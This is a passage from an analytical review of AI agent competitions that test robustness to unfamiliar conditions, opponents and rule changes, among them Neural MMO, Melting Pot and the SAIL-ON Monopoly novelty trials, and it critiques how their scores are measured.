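They did not publish success rates from the real table, which would have allowed a direct check. If the same agent ran in all three settings, the share of the sim-to-real gap that the modified simulator reproduces would be:

Share = [S(ideal) − S(modified)] / [S(ideal) − S(real)].

If an agent succeeded in 60% of episodes in the ideal simulator, 50% in the modified one and 20% on the real table, the modified simulator would reproduce 10 of the 40 percentage points lost on the real table, or 25%. Its success rate would be closer to the real one than the ideal simulator's, but still far too high. Until someone measures this share, the contest is good evidence that agents can fail when a simulator becomes less ideal, but weak evidence about how they will do on a physical robot.

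### A power grid with a changing energy supply

A power grid's operating conditions change with the weather, the season and the kinds of power station that supply it. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest at NeurIPS 2020 that attracted more than 300 participants. An agent had to run a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps without cutting off any customers. It could reroute electricity by changing connections at substations, which was cheap, or change how much the power stations produced, which was expensive. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, which can overload other lines and lead to a blackout.

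The contest had two tracks. In the adaptability track, entrants received training data for five energy mixes, in which renewable sources supplied between 10% and 30% of the power. They knew this range but not the mixes used in the test. In the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The opponent followed a fixed rule and did not learn.

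The organisers scored each agent on 24 weekly scenarios, two for each month. Doing nothing earned 0 points, surviving the week earned 80, and cutting operating costs could earn another 20, while an immediate blackout lost 100. No team earned any of the points for lower costs, so the highest score in any scenario was 80. Teams from the same four organisations led both tracks, in the same order.

| Team | Robustness | Adaptability |
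|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59.26 | 51.06 |
| Huawei | 46.89 | 49.32 |
| State Grid of China | 44.62 | 49.26 |
| Geirina | 43.16 | 42.70 |

Baidu led the robustness track by 12 points, a substantial margin. Its score rose by about 10 points in the final days, when the team began using an evolutionary method, which repeatedly varies a policy and keeps the versions that do best. The top three teams in the adaptability track were within 2 points of each other, too close to rank reliably on 24 scenarios.

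About 15 participants beat a baseline score of 25 in the robustness track, but only about half as many did in the adaptability track. The adaptability track used a larger grid, and Marot and colleagues suggest that training for it may have required more computing power, so the difference does not show that a new energy mix is harder to handle than lost lines.

The scenarios that no agent completed are more informative. The robustness track had nine, nearly all in winter, when people use more electricity and the lines carry more power. The adaptability track used energy mixes with 17%, 22%, 27% and 32% renewables, and the seven scenarios that no agent completed all had 27% or 32%.

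The 32% mix was slightly outside the range the organisers had announced, and Marot and colleagues describe it as a test of extrapolation. But the agents also failed in some scenarios at 27%, which was well inside the range. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the failures at 32%, but a grid with more wind and solar power is also harder to run, and some scenarios may have been impossible. Running a reference agent trained on the 32% mix would help separate these explanations.

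Unlike most robots, the agents could simulate an action's effect on the current state of the grid before taking it, though they could not see later demand or production. All of the top ten teams in both tracks used this ability. The second-best agent in the adaptability track used no machine learning. It simulated actions from a list of 200 suitable ones. A learned policy that is wrong about an unfamiliar energy mix can still avoid a bad action if the action is first checked in a correct simulator. The scores therefore reflect the agent and the simulator together, and would probably be lower if the simulator were slightly wrong, as it was for the air hockey teams.

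For most of the contest, teams could test their agents on a set of hidden scenarios and see how long the agents survived in each. The organisers then used new scenarios from the same distribution for the final score. The leading teams kept their order and had similar scores on both sets. The team UN_aiGridOp scored 10 points lower on the final set, which the organisers attribute to overfitting to the first.

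### A forest in fog

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a NeurIPS 2025 contest of the same name that changed only what the agent could see. The agent has five seconds to reach a grey object in a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs and moving shadows. It receives small greyscale images and chooses how to move and turn. Mice did the same task on a floating ball surrounded by screens. They took about 13 sessions to learn it, and trained mice usually succeeded in more than 70% of trials.

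Entrants could train in the normal landscape and in fog. The test added three more visual changes, which the organisers kept secret. They revealed only that they had made every visual change with either particles or shaders, small programs that alter how a scene looks.

The score combines the average success rate (ASR) with the minimum success rate (MSR), which is the rate in the agent's worst condition:

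Score = 0.5 × ASR + 0.5 × MSR.

According to the Mouse vs AI competition website, both cover all five conditions. The minimum success rate tends to be too low when there are few trials. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 95% in every condition would have an average minimum of about 92.5% with 100 trials per condition.

*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team HCMUS_TheFangs scored 95.4% and placed first on the leaderboard. The team's agent used a small neural network with two convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image. The team added a gating unit, which can suppress unreliable features, and normalised the images before feeding them to the network. The table compares this network with others the team tried.

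| Network | ASR | MSR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-layer residual network | 81.0% | 51% | 66.0% |
| 4-layer residual network | 91.4% | 84% | 87.7% |
| 4-layer network, trained on altered images | 72.6% | 47% | 59.8% |
| Small network | 94.2% | 89% | 91.6% |
| Small network with gating | 95.6% | 88% | 91.8% |
| Small network with gating and normalisation | 96.8% | 94% | 95.4% |

Pham and colleagues treat ASR as success in ordinary conditions and MSR as success under perturbations, and read the difference as a measure of overfitting. The organisers, however, define ASR as the average success rate over five conditions and MSR as the success rate in the worst one. By these definitions, the 24-layer network's ASR of 81% and MSR of 51% imply that it averaged about 88% in the other four conditions. It had a serious weakness in one condition, but its scores do not show which.

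The large differences in the table are probably real, at least for the agents the team trained, but the small ones are less certain. All the minimum rates are whole numbers, which fits the 100 trials per condition that Schneider and colleagues report for the public evaluation. With that many trials, the 6-point rise in MSR after normalisation is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the 0.2-point gain in score from gating is almost no evidence that gating helps. The team's ablation also lists identical results for a network without gating and for one with neither addition, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of normalisation.

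The team's explanation of why normalisation helped is doubtful too. The method subtracts an average brightness μ from each image x and divides by a typical spread σ:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ.

μ and σ are running averages from training. If they stay fixed during the test, an image that is darker by d is still darker by d / σ after normalisation, so the agent's input still changes with overall lighting. Pham and colleagues say normalisation makes the agent insensitive to such changes, which would be true if μ and σ were computed from the image itself. The improvement may have come from easier training instead.

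In CoinRun, by contrast, the deeper network did better once it had trained on enough levels. But that test changed the layout, while Mouse vs. AI changed the look of the whole scene. A deeper network may learn more about how levels work but also rely more on details of their appearance. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the results.

Added variety in training data is useful only if the agent can still learn the task from it. To prepare the four-layer network for a wide range of possible changes, this team trained it on images with artificial rain, fog, darkness, altered contrast and masked patches, but the score fell from 87.7% to 59.8%. The team suspects that its altered images looked unrealistic. RageVLA's designers had more success with varied training data, but they kept only the demonstrations that still worked.

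Schneider and colleagues report that mice kept high success rates in difficult conditions while the baseline agents often failed. Comparing the mice's success rates directly with the team's 95.4% would be misleading, because thirsty mice work for drops of water and lose interest when they have had enough. It is fairer to compare how much the mice's and the agents' success rates fall when conditions change.

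### What entrants could learn before the final test

The contests gave entrants very different opportunities to find out about the changes.

| Contest | Available for training | Feedback before the final test | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air hockey | Ideal simulator | One run a day in the modified simulator, with recorded data | Exact settings of the changes |
| Power grid, energy mix | Five example mixes from 10% to 30% renewables | Survival time in each validation scenario | Test mixes, including one at 32% |
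| Power grid, opponent | Training environment for the track | Survival time in each validation scenario | Which lines would fail, and when |
| Mouse vs. AI | Normal view and fog | Scores on a public leaderboard | What the three other perturbations were |

Air hockey entrants started with only an ideal simulator but may have ended up knowing the most about the test, because they could use recordings of the arm and puck moving to estimate the noise or friction and train for it. A team's poor result may therefore reflect a brittle agent or poor use of the data.

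A leaderboard score provides much less information, but repeated scores still help a team choose between designs. Pham and colleagues publish average and minimum rates for most of the networks they tried, and these rates appear to come from the leaderboard. If so, the team could keep the network that performed best under the secret perturbations without learning what they were. Mouse vs AI's *Submission Guide* states that the final ranking uses a private test set, but not whether that set contains different perturbations. New trials with the same perturbations would correct for lucky scores, but not for choosing a design that happens to suit those perturbations.

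Entrants in the adaptability track knew the most in advance, since they had both the range and examples from it. Except at 32%, a failure there can't be explained by a kind of change that entrants had no chance to prepare for. A failure in Mouse vs. AI could be, so success there is more impressive but failure is harder to interpret. Whether such secrecy is fair is a separate question.

A separate score for each condition would make the results of Mouse vs. AI easier to interpret. An agent's minimum score might currently come from a secret perturbation or from the fog it trained in, and these would indicate different faults.

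## Changing opponents and partners

A robot that shares a room with another robot has to plan around that robot's behaviour as well as the furniture. If the second robot always gave way at the door during training, the first may have learned to drive straight through. It will then collide with a partner that does not give way, even though the room and the task are the same.

A co-player is therefore part of the agent's environment. Let a be the agent's action, b the co-player's action, and q(b | s) the probability that the co-player chooses b in state s. The agent faces these dynamics:

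P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b).

T stands for the rules and physics of the environment. A new co-player changes q but not T, so the same action can have a different result. Driving straight through fails once in 20 attempts if the second robot gives way 95% of the time, but 12 times in 20 with a partner that gives way 40% of the time.

An agent may not be able to recognise an unfamiliar co-player from the first camera image, just as it may not recognise a slippery floor. Unlike a floor, a co-player can also learn and plan. The opponent in the power-grid contest followed a fixed rule, so entrants could prepare for it much as they would for random faults. Preparing for other people's agents is harder, because nobody can list everything they might do. An agent that trains with only a few co-players gets no reward for coping with any others, and its policy can come to depend on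 the habits of those few.

### Adversaries from other training runs

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested how closely an agent can fit a single opponent. Their agents controlled simulated walking robots. An adversary pushed the robot off balance by adding its own commands to the agent's motor commands. The agent's commands ranged from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. The adversary lost whatever reward the agent gained, and the two learned at the same time.

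The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Each agent then played 20 trials against its own adversary and 20 against the adversary from each of the other runs. The agents scored well against their own adversaries but very badly against the others, a problem that the training scores had not revealed. All the adversaries had the same aim and the same limits on their strength, so the agents were failing against opponents of a kind they had trained for.

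Vinitsky and colleagues explain the failure with the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or south. If the robot can predict the wind, it learns to lean into the wind at each point and may then topple when the wind stops or comes from the other side.

They also trained agents against three adversaries, one drawn at random for each episode. These agents still performed well against adversaries from other runs. One possible reason is that the new adversaries were weaker, since the three had to share the training time. As evidence against this, Vinitsky and colleagues point to tests in which they removed the adversaries and changed the friction of different parts of the robot's body. The table shows the average reward in those tests over ten training runs.

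| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against several adversaries instead of one helped the one-legged Hopper a great deal and Half-Cheetah somewhat. The Ant did 10% to 13% better with adversaries than without, but several helped it hardly more than one did. These tests also measure robustness to altered physics, which is only indirect evidence of how strong the adversaries were. Running the agents trained with one adversary against the adversaries from the groups of three would be a more direct check. If those agents did badly, the adversaries in the groups could not have been very weak.

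### Neural MMO stage by stage

Two contests in 2022 tested entries against increasingly difficult opponents and then against each other. Both used Neural MMO, a simulated world modelled on online role-playing games. Each match put 16 teams of eight agents on a newly generated map, with one entrant's policy controlling a whole team.

Chen, Suarez and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*, report on the first contest, held with the IJCAI conference. Teams earned points for exploring, gathering resources, acquiring equipment and defeating opponents. The contest had three stages against built-in opponents:

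1. The opponents in the first stage followed written rules. Some attacked anyone nearby, some gathered food and fled from fights, and some moved at random. Their code was public, so entrants could train against them. Of the 110 teams that signed up, 48 passed this stage's qualifying mark.
2. In the second stage, the opponents had learned by reinforcement learning, but each of the eight agents in a team acted only on its own observations. Twenty entrants won at least some matches.
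3. The third stage used a single network to control all eight members of an opposing team, based on everything they could see. Seven entrants won some matches, and six were clearly better than these opponents.

Each submission played ten matches per stage, and its score was the share it won. Entries that reached 25 points in the first stage could also join a weekly tournament, where each match involved 16 entrants' policies. In the final evaluation, each entry played about 1,000 matches.

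The organisers noticed that some entrants ranked high in the first or second stage but lost their lead in the tournament. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the training domain.

The second contest, held with NeurIPS, rewarded teams for surviving longest and for defeating other agents. The first stage had rule-based opponents, and the second had three types of learned opponents, which the organisers called "reckless", "ruthless" and "coward". *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 entrants won all ten of their matches in the first stage, but only three did so in the second.

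An entrant called realikun came first in both stages and in the tournament, and the rankings of the other two leaders of the first stage also stayed steady. Most other entrants' rankings kept changing. Vanilla, for example, did well in the first stage but poorly in the second stage and the tournament, which Liu and colleagues attribute to weak generalisation. They also describe the entries with hand-written rules as "overly adapted" to the built-in opponents.

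### Other reasons for a change in rank

Overfitting is a plausible explanation, especially for entrants who could practise against the public rule-based opponents as often as they liked. But the rankings would probably have changed even if nobody had overfitted.

Chance is one reason. An entry with an 80% chance of winning each match has an 11% chance of winning all ten. A team that submits ten equally good versions has a 68% chance of getting at least one perfect score. Luck matters much less over the tournament's 1,000 matches, so some early leaders would have dropped back anyway. Win rate also can't rank the 22 entries in the NeurIPS contest that won every match.

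The stages also measured different things. Against built-in opponents, only first place counted. The tournament used TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each entry's skill from the finishing order and the strength of its opponents. A team that usually comes second would score close to zero in the early stages but could have a high TrueSkill rating.

Later opponents were stronger as well as less familiar. In the IJCAI contest, the winning policy explored much less of the map against stronger opponents. This could lower its score even if it had not learned any particular opponent's habits. Chen and colleagues also report that the top five entries scored about the same in the third stage as in the final tournament. If these entries had fitted closely to the third-stage opponents, their scores should have dropped in the tournament, unless the tournament opponents were easier to beat.

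An organiser could separate difficulty from unfamiliarity by building a second set of rule-based opponents that are as strong as the public ones but behave differently, for instance by gathering in groups instead of spreading out, or by retreating when injured. A reference agent trained on neither set should win equally often against both. An entry that nearly always beats the public opponents but beats the new ones much less often has probably learned the public opponents' habits. The organisers of both contests have released collections of entrants' policies, which other researchers could use for a similar test.

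### Familiar setting, unfamiliar company

Melting Pot, a collection of test games for groups of agents, keeps the setting fixed and changes only the co-players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) calls the setting a substrate, which includes the map, objects and physics. Entrants may train in the substrate without limit, but they never train with the background population, a group of agents that the organisers train separately. A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population, and the agents under test are called the focal population.

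Leibo and colleagues illustrate the approach with a manufacturer of self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so it needs to test both. In Melting Pot's resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. This tests whether a group's way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar agents join. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and a focal agent often has to work out their conventions and follow them.

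Producing new co-players takes much less work than designing new games. The organisers can train background agents with rewards that entrants' agents never receive, such as a reward for cleaning, and use simple rules to combine the resulting behaviours. For example, one background agent cleans a river only when others are cleaning it.

The score is the average reward of the focal agents. With N players, of whom m are focal, it is:

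R_focal = (1/m) × Σ_i c_i E[R_i].

c_i is 1 if player i is focal and 0 if not, and E[R_i] is that player's expected total reward. Suppose eight agents pick apples in one resident and one visitor scenario, with these average rewards:

| Mode | Focal agents | Background agents | Focal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 10, 12, 8, 14, 10, 12 | 30, 30 | 11 |
| Visitor | 4, 6 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 5 |

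In the resident scenario, the average for all eight players would be 15.75, which would make the focal agents look more successful than they were. Leaving the background agents out of the average avoids this, but the score then doesn't show whether the focal agents helped or harmed them. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the background agents' average reward, and how evenly rewards are spread among them, as secondary measures.

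The first experiments showed that agents that do equally well in training can perform differently with unfamiliar co-players. Leibo and colleagues compared ordinary agents with "prosocial" ones, which shared their rewards during training. In two coordination games, both sorts did about equally well among themselves, but with unfamiliar co-players the prosocial agents scored closer to random play than the ordinary ones did. They had learned only to cooperate, and uncooperative co-players took advantage of them. In Clean Up, however, where apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

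Melting Pot also has a test in which copies of a single agent fill every place. In a chemistry game, one method did well in training and in other scenarios but poorly in this test. Some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work.

### Reference agents that distort the scale

Leibo and colleagues rescale each scenario's score, much as the Procgen competition did, so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually a specialist trained in the test scenario with the background agents present. If random play earns 3 points in the resident scenario above and the specialist earns 19, a focal score of 11 becomes (11 − 3) / (19 − 3), or 0.5.

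Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0*, and found that this scale is sometimes misleading. In some scenarios, the specialist did no better than random play, often because the background agents were too difficult for a beginner to learn from. The top of the scale is then too low, so ordinary agents' scores look impressive.

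In one cooking scenario, random play beat every trained agent. The background agents were competent cooks, and an agent that moved at random stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered. In a game called Coins, random play scored so far below zero that all the trained agents appeared to do well. Agapiou and colleagues looked at recordings of the trained agents and found that none had learned to cooperate. Publishing the original rewards and the reference agents' scores alongside the rescaled results would help readers recognise such cases.

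### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind organised a Melting Pot contest at NeurIPS 2023, according to AIcrowd, which hosted it. The contest used four games: Clean Up, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game about claiming territory, and a farming game in which berries ripen faster when most plants are the same colour.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists 22 public scenarios for development. In one, the background agents cooperate until someone defects against them and then retaliate for the rest of the episode. In another, they retaliate only after a second defection. For the final, the organisers made 51 new scenarios from the same distribution but varied the mixture of behaviours and the numbers of focal and background agents. The final therefore tested new combinations of fairly familiar types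 of co-player more than entirely new types.

For ten days before the final, entrants could see their scores on a small sample of the held-out scenarios and revise their agents. Each team then chose up to three submissions, and its best score counted.

The top-ranked entry, by Team Marlshmallows, used separate hand-written rules for each game rather than machine learning. In the territory game, the focal agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. If a neighbour didn't do the same, it had to be a background agent, and the focal agents then tried to take its territory and shoot it. In Clean Up, the focal agents first lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others at the wall picked apples. A cleaner switched to picking apples when it had recently seen enough other players in the water.

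The rules allowed such signals because they banned only direct communication between agents. The tactic may also be realistic, since cars from one manufacturer might recognise each other. But a high score in resident mode may then show that an entry cooperates well with copies of itself, and reveal little about how it treats unfamiliar agents. A visitor scenario with only one focal agent would remove this advantage, because the agent would have no copies to signal to.

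In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 26 submissions from the contest across all 51 final scenarios. Most submissions had played 80 episodes per scenario, and eight with lower scores had played 20. The organisers had already labelled each scenario with the forms of cooperation it called for, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate labels and kept seven associated with lower scores.

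For each submission, they estimated an ability θ_j for each label j and a base rate ρ for labels that don't apply. The predicted score in a scenario is:

Λ = the product, over all seven labels, of θ_j if label j applies and ρ if it doesn't.

A submission with ρ = 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5 would have a predicted score of 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or 0.27, in a scenario that calls only for reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues describe ρ as the probability of success when no label applies, but this formula makes that probability ρ⁷. Small differences in ρ therefore produce larger differences in the predicted score. In a scenario without labels, the predicted score is 0.48 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.70 when ρ is 0.95.

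The higher-scoring submissions had clearly higher base rates but were not consistently better at cooperation. Some lower-scoring submissions had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the top submissions may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit.

This fits the winner's use of separate rules for each game, but the analysis can't establish how the leaders won. A high base rate could also come from general competence, such as finding apples quickly, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge. Some labels apply to only a few scenarios, so the estimates of those abilities are uncertain. The model also doesn't include which game each scenario belongs to. If scenarios with few labels come mostly from one game, an entry with good rules for that game would get a high base rate. The findings do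 show that the entry with the highest average score isn't necessarily the most cooperative.

### Partners for language-model agents

The organisers followed the Melting Pot contest with the Concordia Contest, which places agents built on large language models in social situations simulated in text. The agents have interests that partly overlap and partly conflict, and they get no further training for the test situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest and argues that existing benchmarks mostly use either fixed partners or purely competitive games, which leaves out situations where both cooperation and self-interest matter. The organisers' announcement, *The Concordia Contest*, adds that agents should be able to handle differing values and possible miscommunication.

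It is harder to be sure that a language-model agent's partner is unfamiliar. Agents built by different teams on the same underlying model may share habits of phrasing and bargaining, even if their instructions differ. An organiser who wants unfamiliar partners would have to vary the background agents' models as well as their instructions. Reporting results separately for partners that use the same model as the entry and partners that use a different one would show how much the entry relies on shared habits.

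### What a score means against different opponents

Let S(π, q) be agent π's average score with co-player q. An organiser can test the agent with held-out co-players, with the other entrants, or against an adversary trained to beat it.

| Test opponents | Score | Main reason the score could change |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Mean of S(π, q) over the set | The organiser replaces the set |
| Other entrants | Average or rating over the field | Someone enters, withdraws or improves an agent |
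| Trained adversary | Lowest S(π, q) found | The search for weaknesses improves |

A held-out set of co-players gives every entry the same test, so organisers can compare agents from different years if the set stays hidden. The result applies to co-players like those in the set, but an agent that does well with Melting Pot's reciprocators may still fail with human partners or with a kind of deception the organisers did not think of.

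In a tournament, a team's score depends on which other teams entered. Under the rules of the NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO contest, close combat beats ranged weapons, ranged weapons beat magic, and magic beats close combat. If each advantage meant winning 80% of two-team matches, a close-combat team would win an average of 65% of its matches against six ranged teams and two magic teams, but only 35% against two ranged teams and six magic teams.

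Both Neural MMO contests used TrueSkill instead of average points because it corrects for the luck of meeting weak opponents. But TrueSkill gives each entry a single rating, which can't represent cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Tešić and colleagues similarly criticize rating systems that average over such cycles. Tournament results from AI-Olympics also depended on which opponents took part.

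Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for realikun's win. Most entrants played cautiously because they wanted the 10 points for surviving longest. This left them poorly prepared for the fighting at the end, and an aggressive team could become much stronger. In a field of aggressive teams, realikun might have had less of an advantage. But it also won both stages against built-in opponents, so the other entrants' caution can't be the whole explanation.

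The opponents in a tournament come from many designers, who try things the organisers would not have thought of. A tournament is a good test for an agent that will compete against similar opponents, such as a trading program in a market full of other programs. If the organisers keep a few old entries in every tournament, they can also check whether an agent's rating changed because the agent improved or because the opponents were different.

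Training an adversary to beat the agent is a way to estimate the agent's worst-case score, which is the minimum of S(π, q) over all permitted co-players q. Training may not find the worst co-player, so the true minimum may be lower than the estimate. A low score proves that the agent has a weakness, but a high score may only mean that the adversary was poor. In the swap experiment, for example, each agent had learned to do well against the adversary it trained with, yet adversaries from other runs beat it easily.

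An organiser should therefore freeze the agent, train several adversaries against it from different random seeds, and report its result against the strongest. The adversaries for every entry need the same training budget and the same limits on what they may do. Otherwise the ranking will partly reflect how hard the organiser tried to beat each entry. This takes a lot of computation, because every entry needs its own adversaries. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used a similar method in training, with "exploiter" agents that practised against it to expose its weaknesses.

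The worst case matters most when someone has a reason to look for it, as with a program that plays for money or guards a computer network. An adversary used to test a household robot may find a strange sequence of movements that no person or machine would make by accident. The robot's designers would learn more by testing it with a varied set of ordinary partners, including some that refuse to give way in a doorway.

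## Changing rules and tasks without notice

When someone rearranges the chairs in a room, a robot can still rely on what it has learned about rooms. Chairs still block its path, and the door still opens when it pushes. But if the door now opens only after the robot has touched a marker on the floor, the robot's model of the room is wrong even though the room looks the same. The robot has to notice that something has changed, work out what, and find another way through.

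How quickly an agent can notice a changed rule depends on the change. If a door used to stick in 5% of a robot's attempts to open it, three failures in a row would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening under the old rule, so the robot would soon have good reason to suspect a new one. Subtler changes take longer to detect. If someone swaps a fair die for one that shows a six a quarter of the time, an agent needs about 200 rolls on average before the evidence favours the loaded die by 100 to 1. An agent can also be too suspicious and abandon a good policy after a run of bad luck.

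### The SAIL-ON programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a research programme on this problem, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). In SAIL-ON, a situation is novel if it violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in the agent's model of the world. Some teams in the programme built generators of novelties, while others built agents to cope with them (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*). A working group sorted novelties into eight levels. The table applies these levels to the room-crossing robot.

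| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that do not act by themselves | A glass wall |
| 2. Agents | Things that act | A dog in the room |
| 3. Actions | How other agents behave | A second robot starts pushing chairs |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Chairs stand chained together |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Two robots carry a table between them |
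| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything | The door opens only after someone touches a marker |
| 7. Goals | What other agents want | The second robot tries to keep the door shut |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent causes on purpose | The lights fail |

At every level, the novelty can be a new class, a new attribute or a new representation. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) illustrates these types with Monopoly, which its simulator GNOME can alter in hundreds of ways. In Monopoly, players buy properties and charge rent to anyone who lands on them. A player who owns every property of one colour can add houses and hotels, which raise the rent steeply. A class novelty adds a new kind of thing, such as another type of building. An attribute novelty changes a price, a rent or a colour. A representation novelty might scramble the order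 of the squares.

In Monopoly, a seemingly trivial change can matter a great deal. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, normally form one set. If Boardwalk alone turns lime-green, a colour no other property has, each becomes its own set, so its owner can build on it immediately. If both turn lime-green, the game is effectively unchanged. Extra dice also alter which properties are worth buying. A player on Oriental Avenue needs to roll a three to land on Connecticut Avenue, which belongs to the same set. The chance is 1 in 18 with two dice, 1 in 216 with three and zero with four. Sets therefore earn less from players landing on one of their properties after another, while owning all four railroads remains lucrative.

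The researchers who script the changes in GNOME work separately from the teams that build the agents, so no team can prepare for a particular change. The agents must start reacting as soon as the change appears, without going offline to retrain. This favours methods that can revise an explicit model of the game. According to Kejriwal and Thomas, two of the three teams evaluated with GNOME used techniques such as probabilistic reasoning and planning instead of reinforcement learning.

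### A Monopoly agent that revises its model

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures in one of these evaluations. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three baseline agents written by the evaluators. The evaluators introduced a change in one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. The agent's developers did not know which changes were possible.

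The agent looks one move ahead and estimates the value V of the state s that each move would lead to:

V(s) = A + R_short + R_long + M.

A is the value of the agent's unmortgaged properties. R_short is the rent it expects to collect over the next five turns minus the rent it expects to pay. R_long is the same difference over five trips around the board, assuming players are equally likely to land on any property. M rewards progress towards a complete set. The agent estimates how much rent the finished set could bring in, then halves that figure for each property it still lacks. Before comparing moves, it rejects those that would leave it too little cash to survive bad luck.

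Rents, set sizes and dice probabilities are inputs to this calculation, so the agent can replace an outdated value and keep playing. If Boardwalk becomes a set of its own, for example, its owner already has the complete set, so M is no longer halved. The agent can read some values directly from the game state but has to infer others from what happens, such as how much money it receives for selling a property.

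For the dice, it combines its earlier belief with the rolls it has seen. If that belief carries as much weight as m imaginary rolls of each number, the estimated probability of number i after N real rolls, n_i of which showed i, is:

p_i = (n_i + m) / (N + 6m).

A large m makes the agent slow to detect a loaded die, while a small m makes it mistake ordinary luck for a change.

### Measuring detection and reaction

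The evaluators used three measures:

- Pre-novelty win percentage: the share of games the agent wins before the change.
- Novelty detection accuracy: the share of trials in which the agent correctly reports the change and has raised no false alarm before it.
- Novelty reaction performance: the agent's win rate after the change divided by a baseline agent's win rate before it.

Under the detection measure, a single false alarm fails the trial. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game would therefore fail 39% of trials within 50 normal games, however well it detected real changes.

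The reaction measure mixes adaptability with general skill, so an agent whose win rate falls from 80% to 60% scores better than one that stays at 50%. This ranking is useful for finding the best player in the changed game, but measuring how much an agent's performance dropped also requires its win rate before the change.

The table gives the results of the 2021 agent, with the best result from any competing team in brackets.

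| Change | Difficulty | Changes detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 76.5% (63.6%) |
| Class | Easy | 40.0% (20.0%) | 71.1% (58.4%) |
| Class | Medium | 46.7% (20.0%) | 64.9% (61.9%) |
| Class | Hard | 48.0% (24.0%) | 28.9% (43.2%) |
| Attribute | Easy | 90.3% (80.0%) | 70.5% (62.3%) |
| Attribute | Medium | 90.0% (90.0%) | 94.4% (68.5%) |
| Attribute | Hard | 75.0% (20.0%) | 61.5% (46.2%) |
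| Representation | Easy | 52.0% (3.3%) | 75.0% (58.4%) |
| Representation | Medium | 32.0% (13.3%) | 78.1% (50.9%) |
| Representation | Hard | 32.0% (20.0%) | 81.6% (67.7%) |

Under the hardest class novelties, the agent won 28.9% of its games, hardly more than the 25% that each of four equal players would win. One possible reason is that the agent can update a rent or probability already in its formula, but the formula has no term for a new kind of action or property. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not check this explanation because the evaluators kept the changes secret even after the test.

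The agent's detection rate did not predict its win rate. It detected hard class novelties slightly more often than easy ones but won far fewer games after them. It detected only 32% of the hard representation novelties, yet won 82% of the games. An agent that reads the current order of the squares before every move can play well on a scrambled board without reporting a change. The low detection rate would still be a serious fault in a machine that should call for help in unfamiliar conditions.

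The difficulty labels also predict this agent's results poorly outside the class novelties. The paper doesn't report how many distinct changes each row covers, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could considerably change a row's result.

### Why a change can raise the score

The agent won 18 percentage points more games after medium attribute novelties than in ordinary Monopoly, and 5 points more after hard representation novelties. Part of the explanation may be that some changes make the task easier. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, divide changes to a small grid world into three groups according to the length of the best solutions:

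- A barrier makes them longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two.
- A shortcut makes them shorter, as when a locked door is now open.
- A delta leaves their length the same, as when a different key opens the door.

An agent benefits from a shortcut only if it finds the shortcut. An agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. Its score stays the same, but its regret rises because a better score is now possible. A shortcut can even lower the score. For example, if each forward command now moves the agent two squares instead of one, the agent could reach the goal sooner, but its old policy may overshoot the goal.

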